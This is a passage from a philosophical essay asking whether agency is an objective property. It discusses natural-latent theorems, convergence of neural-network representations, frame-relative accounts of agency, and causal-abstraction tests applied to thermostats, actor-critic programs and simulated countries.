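The theorem also holds approximately. If Bob's latent falls short of making the parts independent by ε₁ bits, and each part leaves up to ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell calculate this bound for two batches of 1,000 throws of a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Alice's latent is whether the first batch had more heads or tails. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, because the two majorities rarely differ unless the coin is nearly fair. Bob's latent is the bias, which makes the batches exactly independent, so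 ε₁ is zero and the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob start with the same predictions about the parts, though they can disagree about everything else. Dennett's Jones and Brown, who see different patterns in the same dots, make different predictions. A Martian who had already calculated how every throw would land would not share Alice's predictions either.

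Observers must also agree on what the parts are. Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two particles that are always on the same side of some point on a line. The position of either particle reveals which side they are on. But we can describe the pair equally well by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and physicists use both descriptions. The centre still reveals the side but the distance does not, so the two parts no longer share that information.

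Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives us a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. We have no reason, for instance, to treat five scattered patches of space as a single part. This is a good answer for gases and gears, but it does less to settle the boundary of an agent, because a thermostat's casing and the house that contains the thermostat, the boiler and the householder are both compact regions of space.

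Chan and colleagues raised several other problems, and Wentworth accepted many of them. His earlier theorems were about infinite distances, but useful abstractions often matter only nearby. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem does not rely on infinite distances. Chan and colleagues also asked whether there are separate scales of abstraction with clear gaps between them or whether each scale blends gradually into the next, and the theorem leaves that question open.

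Another problem is that information may be present but unusable. An encrypted letter contains all the information in the original but is useless to anyone who cannot break the code. Similarly, Bob's latent may determine Alice's even if neither of them could ever derive hers from his.

The theorem also treats everything that the parts share as a single variable. If we can work out a gear's speed and temperature from any patch of it, the pair may be a natural latent. But so may any pair of mixtures from which we can recover both, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer speed and temperature to the mixtures. Wentworth hypothesises that most learners will use a fairly definite set of concepts, but Chan and colleagues found no theorem to support this.

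The theorem also does not imply that anyone will learn natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that this is likely, because a learner with limited capacity should tend to keep the smallest variable that still connects one part of the world with another.

### Whether a goal could be a natural latent

If two observers agree on the parts and both use natural latents, their latents distinguish the same states, so the theorem settles the grain of description. It does not settle the boundary or the vocabulary. The boundary is left open because the theorem assumes the observers have already divided up the system. The vocabulary is left open because different descriptions can distinguish the same states. "The dial is at 20" and "it wants the room to be at 20" do so for a thermostat, so by the theorem's standard they are the same variable.

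Goals resemble natural latents in that different stretches of behaviour can reveal the same goal. Suppose a woman plays chess with her young nephew on Saturday and Sunday, and on both days she has the same goal, either to win or to let him win. Each day's games are enough to show which. But each day's games also show her favourite openings, so knowing her goal doesn't make the two days' games independent. Her goal is therefore not a natural latent by itself.

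The theorem still applies to her goal, because Alice's latent only has to be readable from each part, and only Bob's has to make the parts independent. So anyone who can explain everything the two days have in common has a variable that determines whether she was trying to win. This includes a Martian who describes the complete physical state of the woman and her surroundings on Saturday night, as long as he shares our expectations about the games before he looks. Supervenience already suggests that the physical state determines her goal. The theorem adds that every other complete explanation of what the two days have in common determines it too, however coarse the explanation and whatever its vocabulary.

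This is a stronger reply to Nozick than the observation that people predict each other with little effort, but it has limits. A weak player who blunders may look just like a strong player who is being kind. If we cannot tell which she is from one day's games, we learn only that she left her queen undefended, which is a fact about the board. The mouse in a maze without cheese raises the same problem. A variable can also meet both conditions without being a goal, as the coin's bias approximately does.

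A more ambitious hope is that agency is itself a natural abstraction, so that a theory of abstraction would let researchers test proposed definitions of "agent". Chan and colleagues think this would be valuable but is unlikely to work, because the theory is about physical concepts such as "tree", and concepts such as agency seem to them more like mathematical ones. To apply the theorem to agents, we would need two kinds of evidence about each system, such as how it moves and what it is made of, and each kind alone would have to reveal whether the system is an agent. If a robot and a bacterium could both be agents, what a system is made of probably wouldn't reveal this.

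### Evidence from trained networks

Most of the recent evidence on whether different learners converge comes from neural networks. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs with similar lists count as similar for that network. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether inputs that are similar for one are also similar for the other.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. It then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, it found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. The overlap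 was greater for better language models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is complete overlap and chance is about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues suggested that networks converge because fewer representations work for all the tasks as their number grows, because larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and because training favours simple solutions. They also acknowledged that a network built for one narrow job might do better with shortcuts, and that researchers may cause some of the convergence by designing systems to resemble people.

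Some of the apparent convergence was an artefact of model size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, noted that longer lists of numbers can look similar by chance, and that networks with more layers offer more chances to find a matching pair. For 204 pairs of vision and language models, they corrected for both effects by mismatching the images and captions and counting only agreement above what the shuffled data produced. On one measure of the overall arrangement of the data, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but on the measure that counts shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85.

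In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the items in each representation into one network with the smallest possible total link length, then compared which items were directly linked. The links generally matched more closely between more capable models, but this trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives no reason to expect the lengths to match, because it treats two variables as equivalent whenever each is a function of the other.

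The most damaging result for strong forms of convergence is that vision and language models lose most of their agreement about fine detail when there are more items to compare. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged a set of images from 1,024 to 15 million, and agreement between the two kinds of model about the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the small set, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be a poor one, and two networks can agree on it because there is nothing better. In a set of millions, a vision model may pick out a car in the same pose, while a language model picks out a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. Agreement between images and text held steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead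 of the nearest ten.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. This partly fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a language model can't learn the pose of a car from a caption that omits it. But missing information does not seem to be the whole explanation. They also tried captions of up to 500 words, and agreement between the vision and language models stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between two vision models.

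Caption quality also matters. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models. The models' scores on a general knowledge test correlated with their agreement with a vision model at 0.66 when the captions were detailed and written by people, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length reduced the correlation only to 0.59. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement.

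With good captions, agreement between vision and language models rose above 0.3, while models of the same kind reached about 0.5. On the Wikipedia data, about 100 dimensions captured most of what the two kinds of model shared, although the language models' representations had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts a small shared summary like this. However, Herbst and colleagues used sets of 1,024 images, so their results do not show agreement about the finer details that Koepke and colleagues tested. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that some language models are more sensitive than others to caption wording, and that correcting for this changes which models seem to agree most with vision models.

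Another objection is that networks resemble each other because people build them in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and found that untrained models were more alike (with a similarity score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Most of the similarity that remained after training was in how the models processed their input, before the layers where they reached a decision. Similarity between two language models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the same things about the world. The objection is less serious for comparisons between images and captions, because the networks receive different inputs and so have less reason to look alike before training.

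Networks also learn from photographs that people chose to take and captions that people chose to write. Animals provide some evidence that doesn't depend on those choices. Chan and colleagues cite a survey reporting that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to visual stimuli at a particular angle. The survey also reports that the arrangement of these neurons varies between species. *Convergence Without Understanding* similarly notes that mammals resemble each other in the early stages of vision but differ much more in how they plan and decide.

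None of these studies tests whether learners agree about which systems are agents. The networks agree most about broad categories, so they might well group a running dog with a running cat rather than with a rolling stone. Thermostats, bacteria and companies are harder cases that may depend on finer distinctions, about which vision and language models agree much less. Even if language models agreed about thermostats, their agreement might reflect how people talk more than what thermostats are, because the models learned from people who say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold.

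## The view that every verdict of agency is relative to a frame

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies only to observers who already agree on how to divide a system into parts. The other criteria also require a prior choice, such as which data to compress, which goals to consider or which variables to compare. Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable. In their view, a system is an agent only relative to a frame, and the choice of frame is arbitrary.

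A frame consists of four commitments, one for each of the conditions of agency that they adapt from Barandiaran and colleagues:

1. a boundary between the system and its surroundings;
2. a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system is the source of its action;
3. a test for whether it is pursuing a goal in a meaningful way;
4. a test for which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation.

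Suppose that everyone describes a thermostat with the same causal variables and agrees that the system is the source of its own switching. The other three commitments can still change the verdict:

| Boundary | What counts as a goal | What counts as adaptation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casing | Any temperature the system maintains | Any change in output | Agent |
| Casing | Any temperature the system maintains | A change in the system's rule | Not an agent |
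| Casing | Only a goal the system sets for itself | Any change in output | Not an agent |
| Casing, boiler and householder | Only a goal the system sets for itself | A change in the system's rule | Agent |

In the last row, the householder supplies the goal and can change the rule by turning the dial.

### The argument for each commitment

Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person is holding a stick. Whether the stick is part of what acts and observes depends on what the person is doing. It makes more sense to draw the boundary around her and the stick together if she is using it to feel her way across a dark room, but to leave the stick outside if she is guessing its weight.

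Software raises the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Nan Jiang considered a program that uses a neural network to process its observations. The boundary between agent and environment could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. If the early layers lie outside, the agent observes their output instead of the raw data. Jiang showed that even the best rule for choosing actions can depend on where we place the boundary.

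The condition about the source of action is meant to separate systems that push from systems that only get pushed. A wall falls when a wrecking ball hits it, but the energy comes from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings is a better candidate for the source of its own motion. To decide such cases with a causal model, we have to choose its variables. Kenton and colleagues, who devised a method for finding agents in causal models, state that its results are relative to that choice. Abel and colleagues conclude that in some cases one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another does not. This leaves open whether every plausible set gives the same answer in other cases, perhaps including the wall.

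Goals are more troublesome because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sends the signal for 20 degrees behaves as if its goal were to set the temperature to 20. A rock behaves as if its goal were to convince everyone that it is a rock. One goal even fits every behaviour. If a system gets a reward of zero whatever happens, everything it does is optimal.

We therefore need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that preferring simple goals is not enough if the system might be irrational. A chess player who wants to win and always chooses the best move for winning plays exactly like one who wants to lose and always chooses the worst move for losing, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

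Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, though they cite Abel and colleagues only as related work. They accept that any variable in a causal model counts as an agent if constant goals are allowed, but they define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose rule for acting would change if the rest of the system worked differently. The broken thermostat fails this test because it would send the same signal even if someone replaced the boiler with an air conditioner. A working thermostat also fails, because after the same swap it would still close its switch in the cold, even though this would make the room colder.

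However, their condition restricts the rule and not the goal. Suppose a wetter climate would make a garden gate rust and stiffen. In a model that leaves out rust, the climate changes the gate's rule for responding to a push, so the gate is a non-trivial agent with a constant goal. If we add rust to the model, the rule stays the same whatever the climate, and the gate is no longer a non-trivial agent. The remedy therefore also depends on the choice of variables.

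Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the important question is what it adapts to. For example, a program might follow a fixed table that lists one action for each situation. It adapts by one standard, because its actions change with the situation, but not by another, because it always does the same thing in the same situation. In a 2023 paper, Abel and others proved that any rule for acting can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour we decide to count.

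### What follows from needing a frame

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. They make a good case that a verdict about agency needs a frame, but a verdict can need a frame and still be the same across frames. For example, to count the legs of a table, we have to decide where the table ends and what a leg is, yet almost any sensible decision gives four.

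Their claims leave room for systems on which all plausible frames agree. They say that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, but on adaptivity they claim only that many systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. An agent must also meet every condition, so if a rock fails the same condition in every plausible frame, it is not an agent in any of them, even if the frames disagree about the other conditions. Calling some frames plausible already ranks them above the rest.

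Frames that disagree need not be equally good. A flat map of the Earth needs a projection, and different projections give different results. Mercator's makes Greenland look about as large as Africa, though Africa is some fourteen times larger. Nothing about the Earth forces us to use a particular projection, so the choice is arbitrary in one sense, but Mercator's is still a bad choice for comparing areas. The four claims show at most that the choice of frame is arbitrary in this weak sense. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and they suggest investigating Dennett's idea that we should treat something as an agent when that is useful. If no frame were better than any other, no principle for choosing one would be defensible.

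Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent must define its own boundary. Someone who agrees can also object that this boundary fixes part of the frame, so an observer who draws the line through the middle of a bacterium, instead of at the membrane it builds, has misdescribed it. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, defends the related view that agents are real relative to a perspective, but not an outside observer's.

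Abel and colleagues could reply that we have to choose variables before we can tell which processes build the membrane. That is true, but a biologist whose variables were too coarse to show the membrane would have missed something about the bacterium, and would therefore have a reason to choose finer ones.

### Agents at a stated level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders argued in 2004 that it makes sense to call something an agent only at a stated level of abstraction, or set of observables. Their test requires an agent to be interactive (it responds to stimuli), autonomous (it changes state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it changes its own rules), and whether something meets each requirement depends on the level. A rock responds to its surroundings by eroding over the years, and by absorbing heat during the day and releasing it at night, but someone who watches it for ten seconds from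 ten metres away will see no response.

Floridi and Sanders also give the example of a pendulum. If we leave gravity and air resistance out of the description, the pendulum appears to move without any stimulus, so it is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. They say that it becomes adaptable when we include air resistance, and interactive when we also include the whistling sound it makes in the air. It then meets all three of their criteria for being an agent.

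This is hard to reconcile with their view that software that learns stops being adaptable once the user can see its fixed rules. A pendulum slowing down in air also follows a fixed rule. If θ is its angle, *g* the strength of gravity, *ℓ* its length and *k* a measure of the drag, the rule is approximately

d²θ/dt² = −(g/ℓ) sin θ − k dθ/dt.

This equation does not change as the pendulum slows down. If reading the code shows that the software is not adaptable, writing down the equation should show that the pendulum is not adaptable either. The extra detail seems to make the pendulum an agent only because Floridi and Sanders apply their criterion differently in the two cases.

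In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacles also meet the three criteria. If so, we can't use the criteria to decide whether the octopus is one agent or several. Stating the level doesn't guarantee agreement either. Floridi and Sanders used levels of abstraction to argue that computers are or may soon be moral agents, while *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show how computers differ from human moral agents.

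### Relativism, pluralism and objective relativity

"Agency is relative to a frame" could mean several things. Relativists hold that no frame is better than any other. Pluralists hold that several frames are good, each for different questions, and that others are bad. Objective relativity is the view that whether a system is an agent in a given frame is a fact independent of anyone's opinion, like a train's velocity relative to a platform. This view is compatible with either of the others because it concerns only the facts within each frame.

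The best argument for relativism is that every reason for preferring a frame seems to rely on another choice. Which frame predicts best depends on what we want to predict and how much computing we can do, and which gives the shortest description depends on which data we describe. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, draw on anthropology and sociology to dispute the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. If agency consists partly in relations with others, then people who stand in different relations to a machine may reasonably disagree about whether it is an agent.

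This argument proves too much, because some thermometers are better than others even though we can't test them without choosing a standard of accuracy. Some frames also seem bad for everyone. Whatever their purposes, nobody learns anything more about a rock from being told that it wants to convince people it is a rock. A relativist can reply that "learning more" is also a chosen standard, but few people would give it up to keep saying that the rock has a goal.

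Pluralism explains why apparently opposed verdicts can both be correct. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), philosophers who discuss morality and free will usually have in mind a more demanding level of agency than the one where most work on the intentional stance begins. A philosopher and an engineer who disagree about whether a robot is an agent may therefore be answering different questions. Floridi and Sanders advise, "do not ask absolute questions, for they just create an absolute mess," and think many disputes would end if people stated which level they were using. They point out that we can't sensibly compare a thatched cottage with a Tuscan villa until we have said in what respect.

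Pluralists face a difficulty because a question can already assume a verdict. If we ask what a company wants, we have chosen a frame in which the company is an agent, so the fact that the frame helps answer the question is no evidence that the company really is one. We would need to ask a question that doesn't mention agents, such as what the company will do if a tax goes up, and see whether treating it as an agent helps. Floridi and Sanders also leave open why the everyday way of describing minds appears to be "privileged", which a pluralist ought to be able to explain.

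Objective relativity fits the way experimenters work. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats the boundary, the scale of observation and the period over which to look for effects as parts of an experiment's specification. Researchers then make random interventions to test how the system and its surroundings affect each other. Two laboratories that use the same specification should get the same result, whatever they think an agent is. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) likewise makes its measures relative to several such choices, but denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", because the choices are part of defining what is under study. Its comparisons hold only between systems for which the researcher has made matching choices. This precaution is sensible, but if a thermostat scored higher than a bacterium in one frame and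 lower in another, we could not tell from the two results which frame to use.

### Translating between frames

Velocity is relative to a frame, but physicists can translate from one frame to another. Suppose that a woman walks forwards at 1 metre per second along a train moving at 30. Her velocity is 31 relative to the platform and 1 relative to the train. At everyday speeds, anyone can work out one figure from the other with the rule

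v′ = v − u,

where *v* is her velocity relative to the platform, *v′* her velocity relative to the train, and *u* the train's velocity relative to the platform. Both frames also agree on some things, such as how fast she is moving away from a passenger who stays seated.

Even in physics, some frames are better than others. If a child on a roundabout treats herself as still and the park as turning around her, she can explain why she has to hold on only by adding an outward force that nothing exerts on her. In Newton's mechanics, this is a reason to state the laws in the park's frame rather than hers. So the comparison with velocity gives relativists about agency less support than they might expect.

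If agency were relative in the way that velocity is, there would be rules for converting a verdict in one frame into a verdict in another. *Agency under indefinite causality* (2025), a paper on quantum theory, describes something partly similar. It starts with inputs and outputs not yet assigned to agents, which can often be grouped consistently in more than one way. Once one agent is chosen, some of the other groupings may no longer define agents from that agent's perspective, although all of them remain consistent in the overall picture. But these agents are observers in laboratories, and grouping inputs and outputs does not show that anything has a goal.

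Floridi and Sanders link levels through relations between their observables, such as the rule that connects a traffic light's wavelength to its colour. The coarser level must allow whatever the system does at the finer level. They admit that such conditions are generally quite weak and think some levels may have no translation. The relations also translate only observables, not the verdict that something is an agent.

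Combining levels sometimes works better than translating between them. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching a chess game from one end of the board and seeing only which column each piece is in. A rook that moves along its column seems not to move, and captures seem to happen at random. A second observer sees only the rows. Either observer might doubt that the players were trying to win, but together their records give the whole game. The combined description is better than either alone because it also explains why the game looked random from one end.

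Jørgensen and colleagues use a stronger link, a form of causal abstraction that covers agents. They map the variables of a detailed model to those of a simpler one, and interventions on the detailed model to interventions on the simpler one. We can then predict the effect of an intervention either by working it out in the detailed model and translating the result, or by translating the intervention and working out its effect in the simpler model. The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both methods always give the same probabilities. Someone with such a map can use facts about the detailed system to check whether the simpler model contains an agent.

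Such a map still does less than the rule for velocities, because it exists only for some pairs of models and we often cannot reverse it, since many detailed states can have the same translation. It does suggest that observers with different frames should agree on how the system would respond to any intervention they can all describe. Two people who draw a thermostat's boundary in different places should both expect the boiler to light if someone presses the contact shut. But they could agree about every such intervention and still disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent.

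## How agency at one level constrains agency at another

A description of how a system's parts respond to interventions may limit which agents anyone can find in the whole. So even if every verdict of agency needs a frame, a modeller may not be free to find agents at any level by choosing suitable variables. Such freedom would not surprise Rajcic and Søgaard, who think nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

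### Systems that would act differently in a different world

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for acting, if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues think a method based only on what a system actually does, like that of Orseau and colleagues, could mistake such a rock for an agent.

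Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. She chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and she ends up on the side she chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If she chooses right, her chance of getting it is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if she chooses left, it is 0.3. An ordinary causal model of this has variables for her choice, her position and whether she gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each of these a "mechanism" variable, which records how it depends on its causes. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the usual place of the cheese. If researchers start putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time and the mouse learns this over many trials, her decision rule will change. If they move it on a single trial without her knowing, it won't.

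Researchers can identify which variables are decisions and which are goals by intervening on the mechanisms. A decision's mechanism responds to changes in other mechanisms, but stops responding once the decision has no effects. If the mouse's choice made no difference to where she went, moving the cheese would not change how she chose. A goal is a variable whose mechanism still influences some decision rule after researchers have cut off the variable's own effects. Getting the cheese is a goal by this test, but the mouse's position is not, because she would stop adjusting to the ice if her position did not affect whether she got the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies the agents correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally and can learn about every change in the mechanisms.

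Like the rock, a thermostat fails the definition, because it would not adapt to a new heater that cooled the room. But its designers would have made it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the finished program usually isn't, because its rule no longer changes. A program that changed its behaviour when told about the new heater would seem to qualify, though, since people qualify for that reason.

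Kenton and colleagues use the example of a thermometer to show how their results depend on the variables in the model. The full model has three variables: the thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. In this model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If only the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if only the correctness of the readings is left out, the thermometer becomes the goal. All three models contain an agent and differ only in which variables represent its decision and its goal.

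The method does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. When MacDermott and colleagues rewrote the mouse example with the same causal structure but labelled no variable as a mechanism, the method no longer found an agent.

### An actor and a critic

The level of detail can also change what an agent's goal is. Some reinforcement learning programs have two components, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward for each available action, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. That action affects the state of the world, which determines the actual reward. When a model includes all of these variables, Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, neither of which has the actual reward as its goal. The actor's goal is a high predicted reward, and the critic's is to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual rewards.

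The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an apparently reasonable model of an actor-critic program in which only the critic is an agent. Standard methods then imply that the system is not trying to influence either the state or the reward, even though the program as a whole seems to pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues reply that this model is wrong because the actor is an agent too. They also offer a coarser model that leaves out the critic and contains a single agent whose goal is reward. They call it an accurate, less detailed description of the same system, but they do not show why it is accurate.

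### Testing a coarse model against a fine one

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) proposes a test for whether a coarse causal model is consistent with a finer one. Its example of why such a test is needed is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Some experiments found that raising it increased the risk, while others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect.

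Their test is the basis of causal abstraction, and in symbols it requires that

τ(result of *i* in the fine model) = result of ω(*i*) in the coarse model.

Here *i* is an intervention, τ translates states, and ω translates interventions. In an example from Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. If the members of each group respond to the advertisements alike, a model that records only each group's total vote passes the test. But it passes only for interventions on the advertisements, because no intervention in the coarse model clearly corresponds to changing voter 3's mind.

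Jørgensen and colleagues extended the test to models with mechanisms and used it to justify the coarse model of the actor and critic. Their proof is easy to follow with an example. Suppose the program can press one of two buttons, which light a lamp with probabilities s₁ and s₂. The probability of a reward is *r* if the lamp is lit and *d* if it is dark. An accurate critic gives the first button a score of

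s₁r + (1 − s₁)d,

and gives the second the same expression with s₂ in place of s₁. The actor presses the button with the higher score. In the coarse model, a single agent presses the button that is more likely to bring a reward, and the formula for that likelihood is the same. Both models therefore predict the same choice, whatever the four probabilities are. If s₁ is 0.2, s₂ is 0.7, *r* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.1, the scores are 0.26 and 0.66, so both predict the second button. If someone swaps *r* and *d*, the scores become 0.74 and 0.34, and both predict the first.

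The two models give different goals because they hold different things fixed. Changing the rewards affects the actor's choice only by changing the critic's scores, so it has no effect when those scores are held fixed.

The proof assumes a critic that scores both buttons correctly, as Jørgensen and colleagues specify. Without this assumption, the result can fail, because the critic's success depends only on its score for the button the actor presses. The critic could score the first button correctly at 0.26 and the second wrongly at zero. The actor would keep pressing the first button, and neither component could do better by its own standard, but the coarse model would wrongly predict that the actor would press the second. The coarse model also cannot represent someone tampering with the critic's scores, because it has no critic.

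### What the parts can rule out

Two agents with the same goal do not always make one larger agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a game that could describe two friends who want to meet but cannot phone each other. Each gets two points if they meet at a good café, one if they meet at a bad café, and none if they miss each other. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the good café. But if each friend makes the best reply to what the other does, they may both keep going to the bad one, since neither gains by switching alone. The single-agent model excludes this possibility, so it fails the test. It passes if each friend chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. Whether the pair counts as one agent therefore depends on how its members reason. Kenton and colleagues' procedure does not account for this. In a game where a person and a robot shared a goal, it assigned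 all the decisions to one agent, which they acknowledge was wrong.

Jørgensen and colleagues also look for conditions under which no agent can appear at the higher level. Their proposition rules out a non-trivial agent (one whose rule for acting can change) at the higher level if

1. the coarse model passes the test, and some intervention in the fine model corresponds to every setting of the coarse mechanisms;
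2. the mechanisms of the candidate's parts never respond to changes in other mechanisms; and
3. the coarse model does not merge different states of the candidate's inputs.

The reasoning is that if the parts follow fixed rules, and the coarse model keeps every distinction between their inputs, the whole must follow a fixed rule too.

The third condition matters because merging inputs can make a fixed rule look flexible. For example, a lock might open for red badges but not blue ones, in a building where most badges are red on weekdays and blue at weekends. If a description leaves out the badges' colour, the lock seems to adapt, because it opens for most badges on weekdays and few at weekends, although nothing about the lock has changed.

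The proof also requires the coarse model to include everything that directly affects the candidate's parts, a condition the proposition omits. Otherwise, a model of the rusting garden gate can leave out the rust and pass the test without merging any inputs, and the gate is then a non-trivial agent even though all three conditions hold.

With this addition, the proposition constrains modellers. If none of the parts adapts but the whole appears to, the appearance comes from something the description merged or left out. But most coarse descriptions merge or leave out inputs, so the proposition rules out few of the higher-level agents that people claim to find.

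### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested whether countries behave like single agents. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total. The coarse model replaces the citizens with five agents, one for each country, with preferences of the form

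Aq − Bq² − DQ²,

where *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the world total. The researchers then made citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences, and used the result to predict pollution after 500 new interventions. For comparison, a baseline always predicted the level of pollution without any intervention.

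They tried three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit to its citizens. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under the last rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
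|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The coarse model was guaranteed to fit Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives a preference of exactly the form above. The small error in that case comes from the learned translation. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its low error looks like better evidence that the countries behave as agents.

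However, the test is easier to pass than it seems. In the coarse model, each country pollutes

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

Some value of *A/B* for each country makes this equation true, whatever the five countries' pollution levels are. The network could set all five values using the preferences of all 1,000 citizens, so it could have fitted any voting rule whose results it could learn to predict from those preferences, even one that gave citizens the opposite of what they wanted. The network can't fit the random dictator rule because the result depends on a lottery. If the model also included who had won the lottery, each country would behave exactly like an agent with the winner's preferences.

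A harder test would fix one country's pollution and check whether the others responded as the model predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues mention such questions as a reason to model countries as agents, but they report errors only for changes in citizens' preferences.

### How much freedom the translation allows

The network's freedom illustrates a general problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the translation between levels can be as complicated as we like. Passing the test would then reveal nothing about the network. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear translations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them to. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to weigh a translation's simplicity against its accuracy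 without that restriction.

Beckers and Halpern found a similar gap in Rubenstein and colleagues' definition. It lets a modeller choose the translation of interventions separately from the translation of states, so very different models can count as abstractions of each other. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions derive the translation of interventions from the translation of states. Jørgensen and colleagues think any further limits must come from the context. This matters little for the actor and critic, because the translation just drops the critic and leaves the action, state and reward unchanged. A finding that a company or a country is an agent deserves more suspicion if it depends on a translation with thousands of adjustable numbers.

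Even a strict test would not rank the models that pass it. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that an abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction of the original, so there can be a series of acceptable models, each coarser than the last. Their definition allows the series to end with a model that has a single variable with a single value, which is consistent with everything and useless. Both models of the actor and critic are acceptable too. An engineer needs the coarse one to work out what the program might do for a reward and the fine one to repair the scores. Any reason to call one of them privileged would have to come from elsewhere, such as Woodward's condition on variables or effective information, and both of those have problems.

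### Whether the parts gain from combining

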